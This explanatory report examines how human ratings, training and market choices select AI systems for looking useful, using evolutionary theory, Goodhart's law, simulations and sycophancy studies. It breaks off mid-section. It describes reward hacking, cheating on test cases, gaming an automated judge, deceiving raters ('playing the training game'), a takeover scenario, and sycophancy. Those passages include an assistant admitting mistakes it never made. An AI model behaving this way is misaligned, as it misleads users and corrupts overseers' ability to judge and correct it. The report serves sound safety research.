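# How human evaluation selects AI systems: pleasing overseers and evading detection

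## What does it mean for an AI system to be selected, and who does the selecting?

A selection pressure on artificial intelligence (AI) systems is any regular process that makes some of their traits more common or influential than others. Companies strengthen some of a chatbot's habits and weaken others during training, then release one version and shelve the rest. Customers renew some subscriptions and cancel others, and engineers build the next system from whatever did well. The term comes from evolutionary biology, and AI researchers have also borrowed a good deal of that field's theory.

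People exert most of this selection pressure. An overseer is anyone who judges a system and affects its future, such as a paid rater, developer, auditor, customer, ordinary user or, increasingly, another AI. Overseers judge by what they can see. A system's true usefulness is how much good it does, and its apparent usefulness is how good it looks to the overseer. A high rating or a sale can reward either one.

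Most of the systems in this report are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a long calculation that turns text into more text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A model is trained by adjusting its weights and copied by copying them.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Evolution by natural selection does not require living things. In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents in traits that affect reproduction (inheritance), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring (unequal propagation). Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so it could be cultural or genetic. The argument also doesn't require competition for scarce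 resources. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than either can use, the one that divides faster still becomes a larger share of the population. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter on the philosophy of biology, quotes a 1985 version of the argument in which Lewontin called the three conditions necessary and sufficient.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) applies the conditions to AI. Variation comes from many developers making many different systems. Inheritance comes from developers building new models on the most successful old ones, and from rivals imitating them. Propagation may be unequal because, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, systems may spread further if they can act on their own, automate labour or make their own deactivation less likely. *Evolutionary Pressures*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, puts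 it more simply by saying that people copy "more useful-seeming" models more than others. The word "seeming" matters because a person deciding whether to copy a model knows only how useful it has seemed.

Family trees of openly downloadable models illustrate this. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. A child in these trees is a modified copy of its parent, for example a compressed copy or a fine-tuned one, which somebody has trained further on a narrower set of examples. Only two of the 18 children of IBM's Granite 3.1 had children of their own, yet the family included 147 models over five generations.

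Laufer and colleagues found that related models on Hugging Face resembled each other more than random pairs did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to be more alike than parent and child, which biologists would not expect of asexual reproduction. The researchers attribute this to fast changes that mostly run in the same direction, such as a drift from many languages to English alone. They compared the models' descriptions (licence, language, task and so on) rather than their weights or behaviour, so their data don't show how faithfully a trait like honesty passes from parent to child.

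### One model's career

A model that will become a coding assistant begins with random weights and goes through *pretraining*, in which it repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, a procedure called gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes that change. Engineers choose the documents and the measure of error, but no person watches the individual steps, and each change depends only on that measure. This stage selects patterns of calculation inside the network that help with prediction. The documents have also been selected, because engineers filter them beforehand, and some of the remaining text may come from earlier models.

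In the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, usually many times, and a grader gives each attempt a number, the reward. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the steps in high-reward attempts more likely and the steps in low-reward attempts less likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes this effect in terms of "cognitive patterns", computations inside an AI that influence its actions. For example, if a circuit makes a cleaning robot more likely to grab nearby trash, and grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens that circuit. For a coding assistant, the grader is often a program that runs the model's code against a set of test cases. Developers wrote or approved the tests, but during training the tests determine the reward, based only on whether the code passes. If a test is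 wrong, incorrect code that passes it earns the reward.

Many things people want from a model have no test suite. Nobody can write a program that checks whether an explanation is clear or a letter of condolence kind. For these, developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Paid raters read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Raters are too slow to judge the millions of attempts that training calls for, so developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. In the usual method the reward model assigns each answer a score, r, and developers adjust it until

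probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

fits the choices the raters made. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means that raters should prefer A about 88% of the time. The score then serves as the reward for the language model. So the rater selects at one remove. What the rater saw was a pair of texts on a screen, and seldom what happened to anyone who acted on them. The reward model extends those judgements to answers that no rater has read, and any error in them goes along.

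Training strengthens patterns within a single network, but developers also select whole models when they choose a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights saved during training. They often run several trainings with different settings. They compare the saved copies on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), try the models out themselves, and carry one forward. Everything in the chosen copy goes forward with it, including habits that nobody examined. Geneticists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which genes spread because they sit beside a useful one.

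Company staff, and sometimes outside auditors or a government institute, then test the model before release. They look at its answers, its actions in simulated settings and sometimes the reasoning it writes out. Some of these tests are *held-out tests*, whose results developers do not use to train the model. If the model does badly, the developers may discard it or retrain it and test again, a cycle known as developer iteration.

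Mallen and Shlegeris point out that this cycle often works against training. A pattern that earns reward by cheating on test cases gains influence inside the network, but if testers notice the cheating, the model may not be released. Lewontin describes a similar conflict in a fungus, where a mutant particle multiplies faster than the normal particle inside the cell, but a fungus that carries only the mutant dies. The mixture persists because selection among particles favours the mutant while selection among organisms favours the normal form. The AI case differs in an important way, because a release test screens out only the faults it detects, while a lethal mutation kills the organism whether or not anyone notices it.

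Once the model is on sale, *users and customers* do the selecting. They see the answers to their own questions, the price and the speed, and they hear what other people think. They choose among whole models, but also among smaller things such as instructions. A programmer who finds an instruction that works saves it and shares it with colleagues. A company keeps the standing instructions its customers liked and reuses them with the next model. Some systems also have a shared memory, a store of notes that every running copy can read and add to. Mallen and Shlegeris observe that predicting how such a system will behave requires asking which notes persist. In these cases the replicator, the thing that gets copied with variation, is a prompt or other text, and the weights may not change.

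The company decides whether to *retire* a model based on usage figures, running costs, complaints and what newer model is ready. Governments can also force a retirement. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) counts regulators, along with developers and consumers, among those whose choices determine which models people use, ban or copy.

A retired model may still have descendants. Engineers can fine-tune its weights, train another model on its answers, or repeat its training recipe. They decide based on its scores, its sales and their own experience of working with it. Fine-tuning gives the clearest line of descent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a family tree in which every model except the root has exactly one parent, whose weights were its starting point. Descent is less clear when a model is trained on other models' answers, because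 it can learn from several at once. All of these ways of building a successor count as *retention*, as do keeping a system in use and copying it.

### One network or many

Evolution changes a population by making some types more common, while the individuals stay as they are. Reinforcement learning changes one network step by step, and nothing reproduces or dies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* therefore compares gradient descent to the development of a single organism, and uses the comparison with evolution only for the choices people make among finished models.

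The mathematics brings the two closer together than that. Take a list of fractions that add up to one. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) notes that the list can stand for the shares of different types in a population, or equally for the probabilities with which one agent takes different actions. Drawing an individual at random from the population is then the same operation as drawing an action from the agent. The standard equation for how the shares in a population change is the replicator equation,

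dp_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄)

where p_i is the share of type i, r_i its payoff and r̄ the average payoff. Types that do better than average grow. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents this equation as the limit of certain learning rules as their steps become very small, a result it credits in one case to Börgers and Sarin (1997).

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a small language model trained on transcripts of two invented characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions correctly when they are labeled A and refuses when they are labeled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical. After this training, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to label-A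 questions alone, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B.

One pattern can displace another inside a single network, much as one strain displaces another in a flask. The new pattern also brings its own behaviour in situations that nobody scored. As in populations, selection also needs variation, because training can strengthen only what the model tries. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish reinforcement learning without certain kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded, simply because they never tried them.

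Other conclusions about populations do not carry over to training a single network. Two equally fit types in a population keep the same ratio, apart from chance. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that under ordinary gradient training, in a simplified model with fixed patterns, if two patterns tie for the highest reward, the one that starts out more common pulls further ahead. (A variant called natural gradient training recovers the replicator equation exactly.) The order in which habits form may therefore matter more in a network than in a population. Real training also changes the patterns themselves while it reweights them, and Alice and Bob were separable only because the researchers built them that way. A network has one set of weights, so a pattern that training wipes out is gone unless somebody saved a checkpoint. Biological arguments about rival lineages, or about parasites and hosts,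 need a population, so they apply, if at all, where people choose among many models, prompts or texts.

### The Price equation

One formula covers both cases. George Price published it in 1970, and it divides any change in the average of a trait into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the numerical value of a system's trait, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one round to the next. Fitness, w, is how strongly an AI system gets reinforced, kept or copied, and w̄ is average fitness. The first term, selection, is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The second, transmission, is the average difference in the trait between parents and their successors, weighted by the parents' fitness. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) leaves out w̄ because it scales fitness to average one. Dividing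 each individual's fitness by the population's mean, as *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* does, gives this version.

Suppose that 10% of the AI systems on the market bluntly point out users' mistakes, and that people copy or renew these systems 0.8 times as often as the others. Then z is 1 for a blunt system, which has fitness 0.8, and 0 for any other system, which has fitness 1.

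- Average fitness is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.98.
- The covariance is the average of w times z, minus the product of their averages: 0.08 − 0.98 × 0.1 = −0.018.
- Dividing by 0.98 gives a change of about −0.018, so the share of blunt systems falls from 10% to about 8.2%.

After ten rounds at the same rates, about 1.2% would remain. This calculation assumes that every successor is exactly as blunt as its parent, which makes the second term zero. Transmission bias occurs when successors differ from their parents in a consistent direction. It may matter more as AI systems help build other AI systems.

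The Price equation is true by definition, and some biologists criticize it for this. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's stock answer that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to know exactly that, and that the equation is valuable because it defines selection for any kind of thing. It cannot predict that blunt systems will have a fitness of 0.8, so someone has to measure that. But it applies very widely. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) shows that as the members of a population cluster around a single point, the covariance term becomes the kind of gradient step that trains a neural network.

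The formula doesn't refer to what a system is trying to do. Lewontin reports experiments in which bare RNA molecules, which have no aims, evolved in a test tube. When a chemical that slows copying was present, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double and a mutant took 2.0, so the mutant would come to outnumber the original. Without the chemical both doubled in a minute, so the mutant's advantage depended on the environment. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly say that an AI system can expand its influence at people's expense without malice, or even any notion of what a human is. They also think humans have only nominal control over the process, though people who see AI as domesticated dispute this. Some AI systems may well have something like motives, but *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that very different motives can produce the same behaviour in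 training, and a grader that scores behaviour alone will reinforce them equally.

Pleasing overseers and evading detection can both get a system selected by human judgement even when its work is flawed. *Pleasing* means winning an overseer's approval, deserved or not. A student shows a chatbot a weak essay, the chatbot calls it excellent, and the student clicks the thumbs-up. *Evading detection* means having a fault that the overseer's checks miss, whether or not the system intends to hide it. A shopkeeper asks an AI assistant for a spreadsheet that works out sales tax, checks three invoices, finds them right and keeps using it. The spreadsheet gets refunds wrong, but none of those invoices included one.

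## Why might selecting for usefulness produce systems that only appear useful?

The student with the weak essay and the shopkeeper with the faulty spreadsheet each rewarded a system for looking good. Some researchers argue that selection by human judgement will regularly have this result. Their argument has four premises:

1. Overseers reward what they observe.
2. What they observe is an imperfect guide to how much good a system does.
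3. Some behaviour raises the observed score more cheaply than true usefulness does.
4. Optimisation, meaning any search for whatever scores highest, finds that behaviour.

If all four hold, selecting for usefulness also selects for looking useful, and some systems will succeed mostly because they look useful.

The first premise is almost self-evident, because an overseer has nothing else to go on. The second holds for most of the work people give to AI systems, since raters rarely find out how an answer turned out and a test suite tries only a small fraction of the inputs a program will receive. The main exceptions are tasks that a computer can check completely, such as writing a mathematical proof in a formal language. Even then, someone has to check that the formal theorem states what they meant to prove.

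Whether an easy way to raise the score exists, and whether optimisation finds it, are empirical questions whose answers vary by task. For a simple program, writing correct code may be easier than faking it. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a case where faking was easy. A system in commercial use had to identify defects and give its reasons, and an automated judge graded the reasons. One revision of the system's instructions raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised version had picked up vocabulary that scored well with the judge, but it identified defects no more precisely than before.

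Selection can favor outputs that exploit a judge's weakness even if no one, including the system, understands that weakness. Wahi points out that keeping high-scoring outputs is enough to make those that benefit from a scoring error more and more common. But the model has to produce such an output first, since training cannot strengthen what a model never tries. Some scoring errors are also harmless. If a rater gives every answer two points too many, the best answer still comes first.

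### Two early statements

Versions of this argument are older than ChatGPT. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) contrasts goals that are easy to measure with the harder goals behind them. Persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them figure out what's true, and reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime. Trial and error works well for the easy goals because people can quickly see whether each attempt succeeded. Machine learning widens the gap between progress on the easy goals and progress on the hard ones by trying a huge number of strategies. Christiano expected people to cope for a while by noticing failures and improving their measures, until the systems became too complex for human reasoning to keep up. He also warned that if people give more influence to AI systems that "seem nice", then seeming nice becomes the best strategy for any system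 that seeks influence.

In *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra (2022) imagines a company that trains a model called Alex with human feedback on a wide range of tasks. The raters make systematic mistakes, so in some situations deceiving them earns a higher rating than honesty would. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by keeping quiet about heliocentrism. A model that understood its raters well enough would learn to do whatever looks best to them, which Cotra calls "playing the training game". Hiring more thoughtful raters would fix many everyday problems, but training would then reward whatever misleads those raters.

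Cotra concludes that such training would more likely than not end in an AI takeover, given three assumptions: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training can produce systems that do advanced science on their own, and companies take only basic precautions. Cotra adopted the first and third for the sake of discussion, without claiming they were true. The point about ratings depends only on raters making predictable mistakes and a model being able to predict them. Cotra compares small manipulations of this sort to what students, advertisers and politicians do all the time, and does not think they would be catastrophic by themselves.

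### The simplest model

Neither essay says how much true usefulness an overseer loses by judging on appearances. A simple statistical model gives a first answer. Put every system's apparent usefulness, a, and true usefulness, v, on scales where the average is 0 and the standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) is 1. Suppose that the two together follow a bell-shaped normal distribution with correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, appearance carries no information about usefulness, and if ρ is 1, it is a perfect guide. The average true usefulness of the systems with a given appearance is then

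E[v | a] = ρa

If ρ = 0.5 and the overseer keeps only the 1% of systems that look best, the cutoff is about 2.33, and the systems above it average about 2.67 on appearance. Their true usefulness averages half of that, 1.33. An overseer who could see v directly and kept the top 1% would have got an average usefulness of 2.67, so judging by appearance loses half the benefit. Even so, only about 6.5% of the chosen systems are less useful than average, compared with 50% of systems picked at random.

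Stricter selection continues to raise true usefulness, but it raises appearance more. If the overseer keeps only the best-looking one in a million, the chosen systems average about 4.95 on appearance and 2.47 on true usefulness, and the gap between the two grows from 1.33 to 2.47. An overseer who takes the appearance score at face value will therefore be more disappointed as selection gets stricter, even though the systems are better.

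The score also becomes less informative among the selected systems, which all score highly. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) proved that as the cutoff rises, the correlation between score and goal within the selected group falls towards zero, while the group's performance on the goal keeps improving. They call this the "benign" case. So as long as ρ is positive, the normal model supports only a modest version of the worry, which is that selection produces good systems that look better than they are.

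### Goodhart's law

For selection to do harm, the model needs something more, and most accounts of what that might be fall under Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the best-known wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

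*Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) distinguished four ways this can happen and illustrated them with height and basketball. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave each a simple mathematical model.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect in the normal model. Selecting on an inexact measure also selects for its errors, which Manheim and Garrabrant say cannot be avoided. For example, tall people are better at basketball on average, but a random seven-footer would probably be worse than the best player, whose height Garrabrant gives as 6′3″. Regressional Goodhart is by far the mildest of the four types, because the option with the highest score is still the best choice in expectation.

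*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a measure tracks what it is meant to measure over the ordinary range but not at extreme values. Height is usually an advantage in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, grew that tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model produces a very good answer (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a fair one (0.6) another 49%, and a poor one (0.4) the remaining 2%. The reward model scores the poor answer highest because it overvalues one of that answer's superficial features. Across the language model's usual answers, higher scores still go with higher quality, but training hard on those scores would make the poor answer common.

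In *causal* Goodhart, a proxy correlates with the goal, but increasing the proxy doesn't advance the goal. For example, basketball players tend to be tall, but taking up basketball doesn't make a person taller. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggests an AI example. Suppose longer answers tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and training on those scores would then produce longer answers that are no better.

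*Adversarial* Goodhart requires someone with a different goal who manipulates the measurement. For example, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height. Cotra's Alex is another example, since it tells its raters what they want to hear. The models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* were too weak for strategies like this, and the paper warned that its findings might not hold for models capable of them.

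### When the highest scores are mostly error

Without an adversary, the result of selection depends heavily on how large the errors in the score can get, where the score is true usefulness plus an error. Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution but much more common in a *heavy-tailed* one, such as the distribution of personal wealth. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the case where the errors are heavy-tailed and true usefulness isn't. An enormous score then almost always comes from an enormous error, because usefulness alone hardly ever gets that high. They proved that if the errors are also independent of usefulness, the systems above a very high cutoff are on average no more useful than systems picked at random. If the errors are instead independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and true usefulness has no upper limit, stricter selection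 keeps raising average true usefulness without limit.

Moderate selection can still help in the heavy-tailed case. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang combined heavy-tailed errors with a goal that has a maximum, true usefulness first rose as the cutoff went up, then fell back to the level of a random pick. Selection can do worse than a random pick only if the errors are related to usefulness. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the largest errors tend to go with the least useful options, so strict selection drives true usefulness towards its minimum.

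El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a more concrete case, in which an algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure used to choose an algorithm underestimates this drift. Across a wide range of algorithms, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8, which most people would consider very good. The researchers then drew 100,000 algorithms and picked the one with the highest measured score, 61,099. Its true score was 986, while the best algorithm available had a true score of 56,539.

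Even normally distributed scores can lead to trouble if useful and useless outputs have different spreads. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analysed a common technique in which a language model writes many answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose that correct answers score higher on average but that the scores of wrong answers vary more. With two answers to choose from, the higher score probably belongs to a correct one. With thousands, the highest score of all probably belongs to a wrong one, because the wrong answers spread further in both directions. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

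n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

answers, where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. If correct answers score one point higher on average, with standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, the crossover comes at about 3,000 answers. If the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, it comes at about seven. (This doesn't contradict the simplest model, because two bell curves with different spreads don't add up to a single one.) *Best-of-Tails* (2026) reports this kind of decline on three standard benchmarks, two of them in mathematics. As the number of answers grew, the score of the chosen answer kept rising, but accuracy eventually fell.

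Researchers don't yet know how often real measures have dangerous errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models and found that their scores mostly looked normally distributed, with one ambiguous result on random text. That suggests light-tailed errors, but their reassuring result applies only if the errors are independent of quality, which they doubt. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained agents in simulated environments and found that they often raised the measured reward at the expense of the true one. In three of the four environments tested, the two rewards were positively correlated. Training lowered the correlation somewhat, but it stayed high.

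A good correlation measured before optimisation is therefore weak evidence that a measure is safe to optimise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) agrees, and recommends testing a measure under the same selection pressure it will later guide. It also notes that not every measure turns harmful, and that harder optimisation doesn't always make results worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves in an abstract setting that a flawed measure can improve on present performance if the system pursuing it has limited abilities ("Goldilocks' Law"), but leads to disaster if the system is capable enough. If the result holds in practice, a measure that has worked well for years could fail with a more capable system.

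### Eicher's simulations

All of these models describe a single round of selection. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates populations of AI models over many generations. Each AI model is a collection of traits, which Eicher calls beliefs. Every trait has an apparent value, a, and a true value, v, but only the apparent value counts in tests. Eicher labels a trait "deceptive", without implying intent, if it looks good but does harm (a > 0 and v < 0).

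In the simplest version, the traits come from the normal model with correlation ρ, and the deceptive share of all traits before any selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

The formula has a geometric explanation. If Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables, then v = Z₁ and a = ρZ₁ + √(1 − ρ²)Z₂ have correlation ρ. Plotting each trait at the point (Z₁, Z₂) gives a round cloud, with equal numbers of traits in every direction from the centre. The harmful traits fill one half of the cloud, and the good-looking traits fill another half, tilted relative to the first. The two halves overlap in a wedge with angle arccos(ρ), so the wedge contains a fraction arccos(ρ)/2π of the traits, which equals the formula above.

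Half of all traits look good, so the deceptive share is twice as large among good-looking traits as among all traits. The larger figure is more relevant to an overseer, who will be choosing among the traits that look good.

| Correlation ρ | Deceptive share of all traits | Deceptive share of good-looking traits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.8 | 10.2% | 20.5% |

So even at a correlation of 0.8, about one good-looking trait in five does harm.

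In each generation of the simulation, every model takes a test. Each question brings out a few of the model's traits at random, and the model's score is the average apparent value of those traits across the test. Models with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and a parameter β sets how strongly the score affects their chances. At first, children are exact copies of their parents. Eicher ran each setting 50 times.

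The correlation, ρ, mattered most. As ρ went from 0 to 1, the final average true value rose from about zero to 0.40, and the final deceptive share fell from 35% to zero. At ρ = 0, selection raised the deceptive share from 25% to 35%, because it removed traits that looked bad and left those that looked good, half of which were harmful. The final test scores stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43 whatever the value of ρ, so an overseer who watched only the scores could not have distinguished an excellent test from a worthless one.

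Selection strength had surprisingly little effect on the final outcome. Over the whole range of β, the final true value stayed between 0.17 and 0.23 and the deceptive share between 19% and 21%. Stronger selection mainly brought the population to its final state sooner. Without mutation, the simulation can only copy models that were there at the start, and once the whole population descends from the same few ancestors, little variation remains to select from.

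Eicher then replaced the single bell curve with three clusters of traits. Benign traits averaged 0.7 on both true and apparent value. Neutral traits averaged 0.1 on true value and 0.2 on apparent value. Deceptive traits averaged −0.7 on true value and 0.7 on apparent value. When deceptive traits made up 10% of the traits at the start, they made up about 32% at the end, which Eicher calls troubling.

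However, the 10% is the size of one cluster, while the 32% includes any trait that looks good and does harm, whichever cluster it came from. Many neutral traits qualify because their true values lie on both sides of zero. For illustration, if each cluster had a standard deviation of 1 on both scales, with no correlation inside it, and the benign and neutral clusters split the other 90% equally, about 26% of the traits would count as deceptive before any selection. Selection would then have raised the share by about six percentage points, and the threefold increase would come mostly from the change in what is counted.

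The placement of the clusters also determines other results. Eicher gave the benign and deceptive clusters the same average apparent value, so selection on the score could remove neutral traits but could not favour benign traits over deceptive ones. As this setup would suggest, the average true value ended near zero when the three clusters started about equal in size, and selection strength again made little difference.

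Eicher also tested mutation by letting children swap some of their inherited traits for random new ones, which gave selection new material in every generation. Under strong selection (β = 15), mutation raised the final score from 0.70 to 0.96. But with mutation, the true value was slightly lower under strong selection (−0.083) than under weak selection (−0.058), so the extra optimisation had improved only how useful the systems appeared.

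The last set of simulations compared ways of testing, with a fixed test as the baseline:

- A changing test added questions aimed at harmful traits that were common among successful models. By itself it did not clearly change the scores, and it lowered true value by 0.060.
- An improving test became a better guide to true value as the generations passed. It cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points and probably raised true value, by 0.048, though that gain narrowly missed statistical significance. Test scores fell by 0.101.
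- A combination of both, with mutation added, raised true value by 0.122 and cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points, with scores about the same as the baseline.

Changing the tests produced a poor result, even though a sensible tester would write new questions about known problems. Eicher suggests that the new questions temporarily disrupt the population. Another possible explanation is the scoring rule, under which a question that brings out a deceptive trait adds the trait's apparent value to the score, and that value is positive by definition. A tester who asks more questions about flattery but still gives flattering answers high marks will reward flattery more often. If this is right, new questions help only if the marking also improves. Eicher did not test the ingredients in pairs, so we can't tell from the combination's success how much each one contributed.

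Eicher also made the test improve by raising the correlation directly, so the result measures the benefit of better judgement but does not show how overseers might acquire it.

Several features of the simulations limit how far they apply to real AI systems. The traits are independent and their effects add up, whereas a real model's confident tone may be harmless until it comes with a false claim. True value never affects which models reproduce, so even a disastrous trait carries no penalty if the test misses it. Real customers sometimes notice harm and leave, which would make outcomes better than in the simulations. The simulated models also don't adapt their behaviour to the test, and a system that could, like Cotra's Alex, would make outcomes worse. Eicher proposes adding both effects in future work. Eicher also chose the correlations and the clusters rather than taking them from measurements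 of real systems. Finding out how closely approval follows usefulness in a real chatbot takes experiments with human raters.

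## Does training on human approval make models please people instead of helping them?

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. A sycophantic model may drop a correct answer because the user objects, or praise a business plan because the user wrote it. If human raters prefer such answers, training on their ratings will reinforce sycophancy.

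In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave the same argument warmer feedback if the user claimed to like it and harsher feedback if the user claimed to dislike it. When the user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 admitted to mistakes it hadn't made on 98% of questions. Even a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%.

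### Do raters prefer agreement?

To see whether human ratings were responsible, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public collection of ratings that Anthropic had gathered from crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest influences, though raters also favored more truthful answers. No feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points.

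A more direct test used 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers read a user's message stating one of them, then chose between a persuasive reply that agreed and a reply that corrected the user and explained why. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconception and could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic reply 45% of the time.

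Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong or needs to hear something else. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded both whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. Their AI grader matched human judgments on about 92% of test cases. They applied the grader to three collections of human comparisons and calculated a gap, defined as how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

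| Collection | Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators recruited in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where agreeing was right. The last column is more worrying. When people on Chatbot Arena made a moral or interpersonal claim that did not hold up, they were much more likely to choose the answer that agreed with them. Recruited annotators slightly preferred the answer that did not agree with the claim. The collections also differ in their questions, answers and instructions, so the contrast can't be attributed to the raters alone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that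 rewarding a model for agreeing with many valid claims might still teach it to agree in general.

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who rated conversations about personal and moral topics seemed to welcome sycophancy in the form of enthusiastic validation, but excessive deference and flattery put them off. If that holds widely, selecting models by human approval would remove grovelling but keep warm agreement, which is harder to notice.

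Checking whether raters agree with one another may not reveal bias in their ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, which would not show up as disagreement.

### When does training amplify the bias?

A weak preference among raters can still have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Developers usually train a model to earn a high reward while staying close to its original behaviour. The ideal solution to that problem multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how hard training pushes, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then

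change in the share of endorsing answers = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

where the covariance and the average run over the answers of the original model. This is the selection term of the Price equation, with e^(βr) as the fitness of an answer.

Suppose a model initially endorses a false belief in 20% of its answers, β is 1, and every endorsement scores half a point more than every correction. Training raises the share of endorsements to about 29%. If endorsements instead score half a point less, their share falls to about 13%. So the same procedure can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which answers score higher. If the model initially endorsed the belief only 1% of the time, the same half-point advantage would raise that share to just 1.6%, because training would have few endorsements to amplify.

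When training or any other selection is strong, a few endorsements with exceptionally high scores can outweigh a better average score for corrections. Shapira and colleagues trace such score gaps to bias in the raters' comparisons. In their experiments, the gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose reducing the reward for agreement just enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its original level.

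The amount of sycophancy a model already has before this stage therefore matters, and it is large. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. One of these stages is *supervised fine-tuning*, which comes between pretraining and preference training and teaches a model to imitate example conversations. The researchers measured how often each copy gave up correct answers under pressure, sided with the user's opinions, and protected the user's self-image when giving personal advice.

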